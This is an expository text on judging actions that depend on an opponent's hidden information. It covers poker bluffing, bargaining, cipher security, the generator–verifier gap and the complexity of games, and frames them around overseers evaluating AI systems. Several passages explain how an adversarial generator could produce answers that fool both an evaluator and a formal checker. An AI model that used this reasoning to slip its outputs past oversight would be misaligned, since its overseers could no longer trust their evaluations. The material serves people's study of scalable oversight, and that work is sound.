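# Judging Actions Whose Quality Depends on an Adversary's Hidden Response

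## Judging a move against an opponent: the basic ideas

In chess, war, negotiation and lock design, how well an action turns out depends on how the other side responds. Judging the action is harder when that response depends on something hidden, such as a hand of cards or a private price limit. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, supplies most of the concepts for such cases. These cases matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems now bargain and probe security designs on people's behalf, and someone has to judge whether they did it well. The person or system that chooses the action is the *actor*, and the one that must judge it, often with less skill or information, is the *evaluator* or *overseer*.

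A poker player with a weak hand might bet heavily, hoping that the opponent will fold and give up the pot. To judge this bluff, an evaluator would need to know the opponent's cards and how often this opponent folds to such a bet with each hand they might hold. If the bluff works, the opponent usually discards the cards face down, so the evaluator has even less information than after a failed bluff.

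In a price negotiation, the quality of a buyer's offer depends on the seller's *reservation price*, the worst terms the seller would accept before walking away. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle, offers $80, and the seller accepts. If the seller would have gone down to $60, there was $40 to divide and the buyer got half of it. If the seller's limit was $79, the buyer got $20 out of a possible $21. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures each side's share this way, and points out that when both limits are private, neither party knows in advance whether any deal is possible. People can also fail to notice that they got a poor deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week marketplace in which the company's Claude models traded goods for its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better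 deals*, the stronger models negotiated better prices for the 69 participants, and the people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out.

With a cipher, a method of scrambling messages, the missing fact may be one that nobody yet knows. To call a cipher secure, an evaluator would need to know whether any attacker, now or in twenty years, can break it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier observes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can invent a cipher that they themselves cannot break, so the designer's own failure to break it proves very little. His remedy is years of analysis by the best cryptographers available, but even that can miss weaknesses. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message), had come through two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model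 Claude Mythos Preview then took about 60 hours to find an attack that halved the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Last, a staff officer proposes to cross a river at night where the enemy line looks thin. The evaluator would need to know where the enemy keeps its reserves, whether it has noticed the preparations, and whether it left the line thin on purpose. The enemy is trying to hide or falsify all of this, and the plan can be tried only once.

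### The generator–verifier gap

A filled-in Sudoku is much easier to judge. The grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and each of these 27 groups must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Solving the puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a solution takes a minute or two. The result of the check doesn't depend on who filled in the grid or on what anyone does afterwards. The *generator–verifier gap* is how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it.

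The gap between the work of producing an answer and the work of checking it varies widely from task to task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei puts Sudoku at one end, where checking is much easier than solving. Adding two 900-digit numbers sits in the middle, since checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. At the other end are tasks where checking takes more work than producing. For example, it would take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for everyone, though anyone can propose it in a moment. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for code.

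AI developers depend on this gap in several ways. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n answers and a checker picks one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes both methods as relying on the premise that checking is easier. Human oversight of AI also depends on it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) argued that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. He also argued that AI assistants can make evaluation easier still, because a person who could never find a bug in a large program can often confirm one that an assistant points out. Leike noted exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting is much easier than breaking encryption, and doubted that anyone has a good way to tell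 which economic policies are good.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It breaks verifiability into five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is (objective truth), checking a solution takes seconds (speed), the checker can handle many solutions at once (scale), the verdict closely tracks real quality (low noise), and the checker can rank solutions by quality, not just pass or fail them (continuous reward).

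An opponent's hidden information does the most harm to the fourth condition. Whether a bluff works depends partly on the hand the opponent happens to hold, so a sound bluff can lose, a foolish one can win, and the result of one hand is weak evidence about the quality of the decision. Hidden information also makes agreement harder. Two experts can agree on who won the pot but disagree about the bluff because they make different assumptions about the opponent, and neither need have made a mistake. Speed and scale depend on the setting: a computer can deal a poker program millions of hands, but nobody can rerun a war, and a seller who has met the buyer once may bargain differently the second time. Poker and bargaining provide a continuous score in chips or dollars. A cipher doesn't, because one that remains unbroken may be an excellent design or may never have been attacked.

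So having an opponent does not by itself make evaluation hopeless. Leike's example was chess, where a spectator can see who won without understanding the strategy. Nothing on the board is hidden, and the players can play as many games as the evaluator likes.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates best-of-n selection with a checker whose scores correlate only 0.5 with true quality. Choosing the best of 4,096 candidates with that checker yielded 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect checker would have given. The errors in that simulation are random. Candidates designed to score well are a worse problem, so the paper adds a requirement missing from Wei's list, that a checker be robust under optimization, meaning that a generator trained to fool it cannot regularly earn reward for false claims. The paper finds checkers that are sound, quick to run and robust only in formal domains, namely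 proofs, program execution and the rules of games. However, the rules of poker determine only who wins the pot, not whether a bet was wise.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* finds that the advantage of checking does not carry over to writing the specification that the check applies. A Sudoku checker can use rules that already exist, but to check a bluff mechanically, somebody would first have to write down how the opponent plays, which is itself hard strategic work. Even without an opponent, checking is not reliably easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how language models handle factual knowledge, cites one evaluation that found no gap between the two on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

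### When an adversary picks the case

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on an AI alignment forum, makes a more basic objection. Many people believe in the gap because most computer science researchers believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. That belief concerns NP, a class of problems roughly defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so it supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*. As a counterexample, the post notes that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since one line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can decide in general whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

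Commenters on the post discussed why the two tasks differ so much. The program's writer needs only one case and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle anything someone else might choose. One commenter gave a simpler example. Anybody can multiply two large prime numbers, but a checker who receives only the product and must confirm that it has exactly two prime factors has to factor it, which is very hard. In the comments on a related post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, another reader observed that people control how they generate things but not how others do, so writing code can be easier than validating a stranger's. A hostile stranger will look for the case that the checker handles worst.

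One commenter objected that an evaluator need not rule on every case. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that measures 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile. Someone who asks for a program that stops and gets one too tangled to follow can send it back. Another commenter similarly suggested demanding a proof along with the answer and rejecting any proof that is too hard to check. Websites already take this approach when they refuse raw HTML from users, which is difficult to vet, and accept only a simpler format.

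This is a good reply for much ordinary delegation, but it depends on the evaluator recognizing doubtful cases. The post's defender pointed out that an adversary searches for answers that fool both the evaluator and the formal check. Such answers look fine, so nobody sends them back.

The optimistic side also argued that a correct claim of a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed the flaw out, and invited counterexamples that take ten or a hundred hours to check. Anthropic's cryptography work has since produced something close to one. The HAWK attack was comparatively easy to verify because it can be run in full to see whether it recovers the key. The same model also found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but that attack needs far too much computation to run. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed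 nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and spent part of that time learning the subject, so an expert would presumably have been quicker. Still, the case suggests that a claimed flaw is easy to check mainly when someone can demonstrate it.

The forum argument was mostly about an actor who might deceive the evaluator. In the poker hand and the river crossing, the adversary is the actor's opponent, and the actor may be honest. Asking again helps much less in these cases, because the evaluator can tell the officer to submit a clearer plan but can't make the enemy respond predictably. A proof could still help if it covered every reply the enemy might make.

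### The vocabulary of games

We can define the remaining terms with rock-paper-scissors. Two players each show a hand sign at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A *strategy* is a complete rule that gives the probability of each move in every situation a player could face. "Rock" is a move, whereas "always rock" is a strategy, and so is "rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter of the time each". Someone who watches a single round sees a move and has to guess the strategy behind it.

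The game is one of *imperfect information*, meaning the players do not see everything relevant. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this by drawing the game with one player moving second without seeing the first player's choice, which is strategically the same as both moving at once. The game is also *zero-sum*, since one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

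A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the opponent. Against "always rock", it is "always paper", which wins every round. Against the player who shows rock half the time, it is again "always paper", which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. But a player who settles on paper loses every round to an opponent who switches to scissors. In *StratFormer*, a study of poker programs that adapt to their opponents, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) stress that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

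An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here, both players show each sign a third of the time. Every strategy averages zero against that mixture, so neither player has a reason to change. The equilibrium mixture depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues use a variant in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double, and its equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. A player who kept to equal thirds in that variant would lose an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always showed rock.

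That loss is the strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much worse than the equilibrium value it does against the opponent's best response. In the ordinary game, "always rock" has an exploitability of 1, the half-rock player has 0.25, and equal thirds has 0. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for several kinds of game, describes equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games as "perfect defence" because on average it does not lose to anyone. But equilibrium play can miss chances to win. Equal thirds only breaks even against an opponent who always shows rock, when paper would win every time. The guarantee also means less outside two-player zero-sum games. A price negotiation, for example, is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose when a worthwhile deal falls through.

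Exploitability lets an evaluator grade a strategy without knowing who the opponent will be. But the evaluator must have the whole strategy and be able to find the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, finding that response takes a few lines of arithmetic. With a bluff, an offer, a cipher or a plan of attack, the evaluator often sees only one action and may be unable to work out the best reply. When does judging such an action take as much strategic reasoning as choosing it, and what can an overseer do in those cases?

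## Why a single move has no fixed value when information is hidden

An evaluator can judge a chess move from the position on the board. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the minimax algorithm, which does this by starting from finished games, whose results are known, and working backwards. If White can move to a winning position, the current position is also winning for White, and if every available move loses, the current position is lost. With enough computing time, the algorithm would give each position a single value under best play (win, draw or loss). Chess engines stop after some number of moves and estimate the values of the positions they reach, but the logic is the same. Apart from details such as castling rights, a position's value doesn't depend on how the players reached it or what either of them would have done in another position.

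In poker, the value of a bet depends on both players' whole strategies, including what they would have done with cards they do not hold. Even a game with one card and one bet shows this.

### A bluffing game, worked in full

Two players compete for a pot of 1 chip. The actor holds either a sure winner or a sure loser, with equal probability, and only the actor knows which. The actor can check, which ends the game and gives the pot to the better hand, or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1 chip, in which case the better hand wins all the chips. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves this game for any pot, bet and probability of a winner, and describes a very similar situation in a hand of five-card stud.

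The chips already in the pot belong to neither player, so they count as a gain for whoever takes them. With a winning hand, the actor earns 1 by checking, 1 by betting if the opponent folds, and 2 by betting if the opponent calls. Betting a winning hand is never worse than checking it, so the actor always bets it. With a losing hand, the actor earns 0 by checking, 1 by bluffing if the opponent folds, and −1 by bluffing if the opponent calls. The remaining unknowns are how often the actor should bluff and how often the opponent should call.

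Suppose the opponent calls with probability *c*. A bluff then earns (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−1), or 1 − 2*c*, on average. The actor should therefore bluff with every losing hand if the opponent calls less than half the time, and never bluff if the opponent calls more than half the time. At exactly one half, a bluff is worth 0, the same as checking.

Now suppose the actor bluffs with a fraction *b* of losers. By calling, the opponent gains 2 chips against a bluff (the pot and the actor's bet) and loses 1 against a winner. Winners and losers are equally common, so the actor makes *b* bluffs for every bet with a winner, and calling them all gains a net 2*b* − 1 chips. When *b* is one half, or one bluff for every two bets with a winner, this gain is zero and the opponent does equally well by calling or folding.

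So at equilibrium the actor bets every winner and half the losers, and the opponent calls half the time. Winners earn 1.5 on average and losers earn 0, which gives the actor 0.75 per game. Each player chooses a frequency that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching, a method that Ferguson and Ferguson call the indifference principle. This table shows what the actor earns on average when either side does something else:

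| With a loser, the actor | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Opponent calls half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| never bluffs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| bluffs half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| always bluffs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Never bluffing and always bluffing each earn only 0.5 against the opponent's best response, so each has an exploitability of 0.25. Schmid notes that chess always has an optimal strategy without randomness, but in this game the opponent can exploit any rule that plays all losing hands the same way.

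### Why "assume best play" does not settle it

The same bet with the same losing card can be worth +1, 0 or −1, depending on how often the opponent calls. Assuming the best possible reply, as chess players do, doesn't settle the bet's value, because the opponent can't see the card and the best reply depends on how often the actor bluffs. If the actor bluffs with 49% of losing cards, the opponent does best to fold every time and each bluff earns 1, but at 51% the opponent does best to call every time and each bluff loses 1. An evaluator whose estimate of the actor's bluffing rate is off by two percentage points can therefore mistake a bluff that loses 1 for one that earns 1, even though the actor's average is 0.745 in both cases. Schmid finds that, in general, a small change in the probabilities of the hidden holdings can drastically change the values of individual holdings while barely changing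 the value of the whole game.

The value also depends on cards that the actor might have held but didn't. A player's *range* is the set of hidden holdings the player could have given the play so far, with the probability of each. In the game above, the actor's range before betting is half winners and half losers. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the equilibrium frequencies for other ranges. If the actor holds a winner only a quarter of the time, and the bet still equals the pot, the actor should bluff with one loser in six. Ferguson and Ferguson's solution implies that if winners make up more than two thirds of the range, the actor should bet every hand and the opponent should always fold. A bluff is then worth +1, even though the losing card, the pot and the bet are the same as before.

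*Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) illustrates this with a game that uses numbered cards and pot-sized bets. It compares the first player's equilibrium action in three cases: both players can hold any card, the first player holds a 10 or a 1 against an opponent's 5, and the first player holds a 5 against an opponent's 10 or 1. In the second case, the first player has good reason to bet, as in the bluffing game. In the third, a bet achieves little, because an opponent with a 10 will call and an opponent with a 1 will fold a hand that was already losing.

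In real poker, the range itself is hard to establish. In Ferguson and Ferguson's model, both players know the probability of a winner. In an actual hand, that probability depends on everything both players did in the earlier betting rounds, and the Fergusons think it would be remarkable if the two players arrived at the same figure. An evaluator would also have to work out this probability.

### What one bluff reveals about the actor

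Suppose the evaluator sees the actor's card and watches the actor bet with a losing one. This rules out only the strategy of never bluffing. A player who follows the equilibrium bets half the time with a losing card, and a player who always bluffs bets every time. If the evaluator considered these two types equally likely beforehand, the probability that the actor always bluffs rises from one half to two thirds.

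To say more about a bet with a losing hand, the evaluator needs to know how often the actor would have checked that hand, whether the actor would have bet a winning hand, and whether that bet would have been the same size. An actor who bets 1 chip with winning hands and half a chip with losing hands reveals to the opponent which kind they hold, even though neither bet looks strange on its own.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests poker programs, including language models, by having them play against a strong AI whose strategy is close to equilibrium. The paper distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An *expected-value mistake* is an action that equilibrium play never takes in a given situation and that loses value against a perfect opponent. A *frequency mistake* is an action that equilibrium play sometimes takes but the player takes too often or too rarely.

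In the bluffing game, checking a winning card is an expected-value mistake because it earns 1 against the equilibrium opponent, while betting would earn 1.5. Anyone who sees the card and knows the solution can identify the mistake. Always bluffing is a frequency mistake. A perfect player might have made any one of those bluffs with the same card, so no single bluff is wrong. The mistake is bluffing too often, which can't be identified from a single action.

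Playing against a perfect opponent does not expose the error either. In the last column of the table, the actor earns 0.75 whether it bluffs never, half the time or always. Frequency mistakes lower the actor's payoff only when an opponent notices and adapts. Every mistake in rock-paper-scissors is a frequency mistake. The AI in the benchmark doesn't adjust to its opponents, so Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect only expected-value mistakes.

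Provost and colleagues did find signs of the other kind when they charted what the language models did with every possible starting hand. When facing an opening bet, GPT-5.3 raised with only the very best hands and called with almost all the rest. Raising with a pair of aces is sensible, and an evaluator who saw only that hand would approve. But because the model hardly ever raised with anything weaker, an alert opponent could fold whenever it raised. They think the models maximize the value of the hand they hold without accounting for the range of hands their actions imply.

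Equilibrium play can also look inconsistent to someone watching a single hand. Ferguson and Ferguson extend the bluffing game to two rounds of pot-sized bets. If the actor holds a winner one time in three, the solution is to bluff with five eighths of losers in the first round and, if the opponent calls, to continue with two fifths of those bluffs in the second. A perfect player therefore gives up three times in five after a bluff is called, though an observer who sees this happen once may think the player lost their nerve.

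An actor may also depart from the equilibrium frequency to exploit an opponent who folds too often. To tell this from recklessness, the evaluator would need to know what the actor had reason to believe about the opponent.

### Checking a strategy one decision at a time

When information is hidden, an evaluator with access to a player can ask what it would do in each situation, find that every answer matches equilibrium play, and still have a player that is easy to beat. This check does work in games without hidden information, such as chess. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* that in such games, a player does as well as an equilibrium player if each of its decisions matches some strategy that is optimal from every position.

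One example is a variant of matching pennies. The first player secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin flip then puts the second player in one of two otherwise identical situations, "left" or "right". The second player also picks heads or tails, winning a point if the picks differ and losing one if they match. The second player can't be exploited if they play heads half the time on average across the two situations. Always playing heads on the left and tails on the right is therefore an equilibrium strategy, and so is tossing a fair coin in both. But a player who combines the two, always playing heads on the left and tossing a coin on the right, will play heads three quarters of the time. An opponent who always picks heads then gains half a point per game on average, even though each of the player's decisions matches an equilibrium strategy.

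Šustr and colleagues found this fault in Online Outcome Sampling, a search method its designers had considered safe. The method computes a new strategy for each situation that arises. In the pennies game, each of those strategies had an exploitability of about 0.001, but combining them produced play with an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million rounds of computation.

Even a complete set of answers can mislead if the program remembers earlier questions. Šustr and colleagues describe a toy program that plays heads in whichever situation it meets first, plays tails in the other, and then sticks to those choices. An evaluator who asks about both situations will record one heads and one tails, a strategy that nobody can exploit. But the program always plays heads in its first game, so an opponent who knows this will always win that game.

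Equilibrium theory sometimes permits many replies to the same move. Suppose the actor in the bluffing game may bet any amount up to 1 chip. At equilibrium the actor always bets the full chip, but this actor bets half a chip. Ferguson and Ferguson report a result that the opponent may call anywhere from two thirds of the time to every time, consistent with equilibrium. To choose among these replies, the opponent (or someone judging the opponent) needs a view about what sort of player makes such a bet. Most earlier proposals assume that players make every possible mistake with some tiny probability. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, assumes instead that the other player is as rational as the observed mistake allows. In a simplified poker game, this assumption selects one equilibrium, while the earlier assumptions leave infinitely many. The bet itself cannot confirm that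 the assumption is true of the player.

### How programs put a value on hidden situations

Poker programs have to solve a version of the evaluator's problem. They can't search to the end of every possible hand, so they need values for the situations where the search stops. Giving each situation a single value, as chess programs do, fails in poker. Suppose a program searches the bluffing game only as far as the actor's decision and fills in the equilibrium values from there. With a losing hand, bluffing and checking both have a value of 0, so the program might settle on bluffing every time.

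Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show the same failure in a version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors counts double. Every move is worth 0 at equilibrium, so a program cannot work out the equilibrium mixture from those values alone. The error is to treat the opponent's strategy as fixed when the opponent can adapt.

One solution is to attach values to ranges. In Schmid's comparison, a chess value function takes a position and returns one number, while a poker value function takes everything both players can see, plus a range for each player, and returns a separate value for each holding.

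The bluffing game shows why this helps. After an equilibrium bet, the actor's range is two thirds winners and one third losers. If the opponent folds, every hand earns 1. If the opponent calls, winners earn 2 and losers lose 1, for an average of 1 across the range. The range is worth 1 whatever the opponent does, while the bluff on its own can be worth anything from −1 to +1.

Brown and colleagues built their 2020 poker program, ReBeL, on this idea, and explained it with an imaginary referee. Each player receives one of 52 cards, but only the referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players hear the announcements, so they can update the probability of each card after each action. This game is strategically identical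 to the ordinary one, yet neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. The state of play consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and in two-player zero-sum games every such state has a single value, much like a chess position. A move in this game is a set of 156 probabilities, three for each card, which makes it a plan for the player's whole range of possible cards.

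Real opponents don't announce their probabilities, so ReBeL has to supply them itself. It improves strategies for both players over repeated rounds, picks one round at random, and acts as if both sides were following the strategies from that round. Brown and colleagues proved that, with accurate enough values, this approximates equilibrium play even when the opponent's strategy is unknown. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, over 7,500 hands. But the proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, and the input grows with the number of possible holdings. Brown and colleagues consider the method intractable for Recon Chess, a game with very little shared information. Applying it to the possible arrangements of an enemy army would presumably be even harder.

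The other solution is *depth-limited solving*, the subject of the 2018 paper. Where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game, and each choice gives the situation a different value. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them.

In the bluffing game, two continuations are enough, "always fold" and "always call". The opponent picks "always fold" if the program bluffs too rarely and "always call" if it bluffs too often. The program can guarantee itself the most, 0.75, by bluffing with half its losing cards. This is the equilibrium answer, which the single values could not provide. Without the rule about identical situations, the opponent would fold against winning cards and call against bluffs, as if the program's card were face up.

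For full-scale poker, Brown, Sandholm and Amos started from a rough approximation of equilibrium play and produced the continuations in two ways. The first method distorted the opponent's part of that strategy, for instance by giving folding ten times its usual weight. The second computed a strong reply to the program's current play, added it to the list, solved again and repeated. Their program, Modicum, used ten continuations at the end of the first betting round and four at the end of the second. It narrowly beat two earlier champion programs, by 6 and 11 thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand. A version with a single value per situation lost to the first program by 10 thousandths and roughly tied with the second.

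The method's result depends on which continuations are on the list. The paper proves that the result belongs to an equilibrium if the list is long enough, and in poker a list of fewer than ten strategies worked well. But if the list for the bluffing game contained only "always fold", the program would bluff every time. An evaluator who judges a plan against a handful of enemy responses can likewise overrate the plan if the list omits the response that would defeat it.

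Depth-limited solving also took much less computation. Modicum needed about 700 processor-core hours of preparation, whereas DeepStack, an earlier program that used range-based values, needed more than a million. DeepStack had to learn what happens when both sides play well from any pair of ranges, while Modicum only had to learn how various replies fare against one strategy that was already good. An evaluator without such a strategy would first have to find one.

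## How hard it is, in computational terms, to check a move

An evaluator who could value every legal move exactly could also play perfectly by choosing the move with the highest value. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, 35 evaluations would be enough to find the best one. Evaluating a single move exactly therefore takes at least a thirty-fifth of the work needed to play perfectly. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction*.

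Comparing moves is not much easier than rating them if the comparisons must always be right, because a knockout tournament among the 35 moves finds the best one in 34 comparisons. But a real evaluator may only have to compare two plans put forward by a staff officer, one of which may be plainly worse, or may only have to catch large errors. Catching large errors is not enough for perfect play, since a player who avoids every move that loses more than 0.05 points can still lose 2 points over 40 moves.

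One can also know the value of a position without knowing how to play it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own two sides. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2001) retells John Nash's proof that the first player can always win from the empty board. Hex has no draws, so if the first player could not force a win, the second player could. But then the first player could place one stone anywhere and follow the second player's winning strategy from there, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. The two players cannot both have a winning strategy, so the first player must have one. The proof does not show what the winning moves are. It gives a value only for the empty board, whereas the reduction needs a value for the position after each move.

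Hidden information makes the reduction fail for a different reason. In the bluffing game, a player could not work out how often to bluff even from perfect ratings of single moves.

### Claims about every reply

A filled-in grid is enough to prove that a Sudoku has a solution. The claim that a chess move wins has a more complicated form: for every reply there is a move such that for every further reply there is another move, and so on until checkmate. Logicians call "for every" and "there is" *quantifiers*, and this claim alternates between them. If Black always has 30 legal replies, a complete proof that White can mate in three moves has to cover 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. A proof of mate in ten has to cover about 20 trillion.

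The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose a lamp lights when two switches are in different positions. One player wants the lamp on, the other wants it off, and each sets one switch. Whoever goes second wins, because they can see how the first switch is set. For every position of the first switch, some position of the second lights the lamp, but no single position of the second lights it for every position of the first.

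Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. They call growth *polynomial* if it follows a fixed power of the size, such as its square, and treat polynomial time as efficient. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time, where adding one unit to the input can double the work or worse. NP lies within PSPACE, and PSPACE within EXPTIME. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in that class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

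With many switches, set in turn, and a complicated circuit, deciding who wins the lamp game is PSPACE-complete. If every win had a short proof that a checker could confirm quickly, NP would equal PSPACE, which few theorists believe. (A checker who can question two competing experts can do better, as the section on debate explains.)

### Chess and Go on boards of any size

To judge a chess move exactly, an evaluator has to decide who wins from the resulting position. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so theorists study versions on an n × n board and ask how the work grows with n. As Demaine and Hearn report, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete. In their version, each side has one king and a number of other pieces that grows with the board, and the problem is to decide who can force checkmate from an arbitrary position.

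Theorists have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time solution, so every method for generalized chess must take exponential time on some positions. The result for the lamp game is weaker because it rules out a fast method only under the unproven assumption that PSPACE is larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

Much of the difference comes from how long a game can last. Every move in Othello fills a square, so a game on an n × n board must end within n² − 4 moves, and deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete. Generalized checkers is also PSPACE-complete if the rules set a polynomial limit on the number of moves between captures, but EXPTIME-complete if there is no limit.

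Lichtenstein and Sipser's *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* shows how to turn a game like the lamp game into a Go position. Black has almost surrounded one huge white group, and the game depends on whether it survives. White's only escape is a gap that leads into a network of channels. At each junction one of the players chooses the route, and a player who departs from the expected moves loses within a few turns. Black can capture the group exactly when the player who wants the lamp on can win, so anyone who can judge whether the group will live can solve the lamp game.

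J. M. Robson later proved that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. The proof uses *ko*, a situation where a special rule stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever. Under other rules, the results in Demaine and Hearn's survey show only that Go is at least PSPACE-hard and that exponential memory is enough to solve it, which leaves a wide range of possible complexity.

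Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* shows that deciding who wins a Go endgame is PSPACE-hard even when the board has split into separate local fights, each with a game tree of manageable size. The difficulty arises because a player can move in only one fight each turn. An evaluator who correctly judges each part of a plan may therefore still be unable to judge the whole.

### What private information adds

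In *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, Reif (1984) constructed games with private information that are as hard as any reasonable game of that kind. Deciding the outcome from a given starting position is complete for *doubly exponential* time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n. When n is 10, 2ⁿ is about a thousand, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. Reif also studied "blindfold" games, in which the second player cannot change the shared part of the position. Several of these are complete for exponential memory.

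Checking a move is harder when the position is hidden, partly because the player has to keep track of every position it might be. A game with 50 positions has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of them. Chatterjee and Doyen's *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games* surveys games in which the players move a token around a network and one of them tries to reach a target. If both players see everything, deciding whether the player trying to reach the target can be certain of success takes time proportional to the size of the network. If that player sees only part of the position, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. How much the opponent can see makes no difference to this question, because a plan that is certain to succeed must work even if the opponent guesses correctly by luck.

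*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) gives the corresponding results for games that have a short description and last a polynomial number of moves. The table compares these findings. The hidden-information entry in its first row applies when both players remember everything they have seen and may randomize.

| Kind of game | Both players see everything | Hidden information |
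|---|---|---|
| Short description, polynomial number of moves | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Short description, no limit on moves | EXPTIME | Doubly exponential time |
| All positions listed, a player must be certain to reach a target | Linear time | EXPTIME |
| The same, but no position can recur | Linear time | PSPACE |

Asking only for rough answers often does not avoid these results in the worst case. Feigenbaum reports that in hidden-information games with many rounds, distinguishing a player who can win two thirds of the time from one who can win only a third of the time is as hard as computing the exact value. Rough judging becomes easier when the game has a single round, dropping from EXPTIME to PSPACE. Even when everything is visible and the opponent only tosses coins, there are games in which the player either can win for certain or has almost no chance, and deciding which is PSPACE-hard.

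Moves are harder still to check when teammates see different things. Demaine and Hearn proved in *Constraint Logic* that some team games with three players on two sides and no limit on length are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a team can force a win. Although the board is finite and positions must eventually recur, the players cannot tell when that has happened, so they may need to remember the entire history. A military headquarters and its scattered units form such a team, but their operations end, and team games of limited length are decidable, though very hard.

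### Where checking stays cheap

When the game tree is small enough to write out, an evaluator can find the best response to a fixed strategy in one pass. The evaluator treats the actor's moves as chance events with known probabilities and works backwards through the tree, as in minimax. At each of the opponent's decisions, the evaluator weights the actor's possible holdings by their probabilities and picks the action with the best average result for the opponent. This gives the strategy's exploitability, provided the opponent remembers what has happened so far.

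Finding an equilibrium in such a tree is also manageable if the game is zero-sum and has two players. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed in the 1990s that the problem can be written as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, whose size is proportional to that of the tree. A pair of strategies then serves as a certificate that anyone can check.

Suppose that in the lamp game neither player sees the other's switch. If the player who wants the lamp on tosses a coin, the lamp lights half the time whatever the opponent does. If the opponent tosses a coin, no strategy can light it more than half the time. These limits are equal, so both strategies are optimal. Now suppose someone proposes setting the first switch to "up" 60% of the time. An opponent who always chooses "up" limits this strategy to 40%. Since no strategy can achieve more than 50% against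 the opponent's coin toss, the proposal falls short of the best by at most 10 percentage points. The evaluator can check this without knowing where either strategy came from or trusting whoever supplied it.

This convenience depends on the players understanding the stakes equally well. *Limited-perception games* (Jia and Rinard, 2024) studies games in which one player perceives the payoffs more accurately than the other. Even when these games are zero-sum, finding an equilibrium is as hard as in games that are not zero-sum. However, for any margin of error, there is an approximate equilibrium with a compact description, so a trusted source could give it to the players even if they could not find it themselves.

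### Checking an equilibrium in larger games

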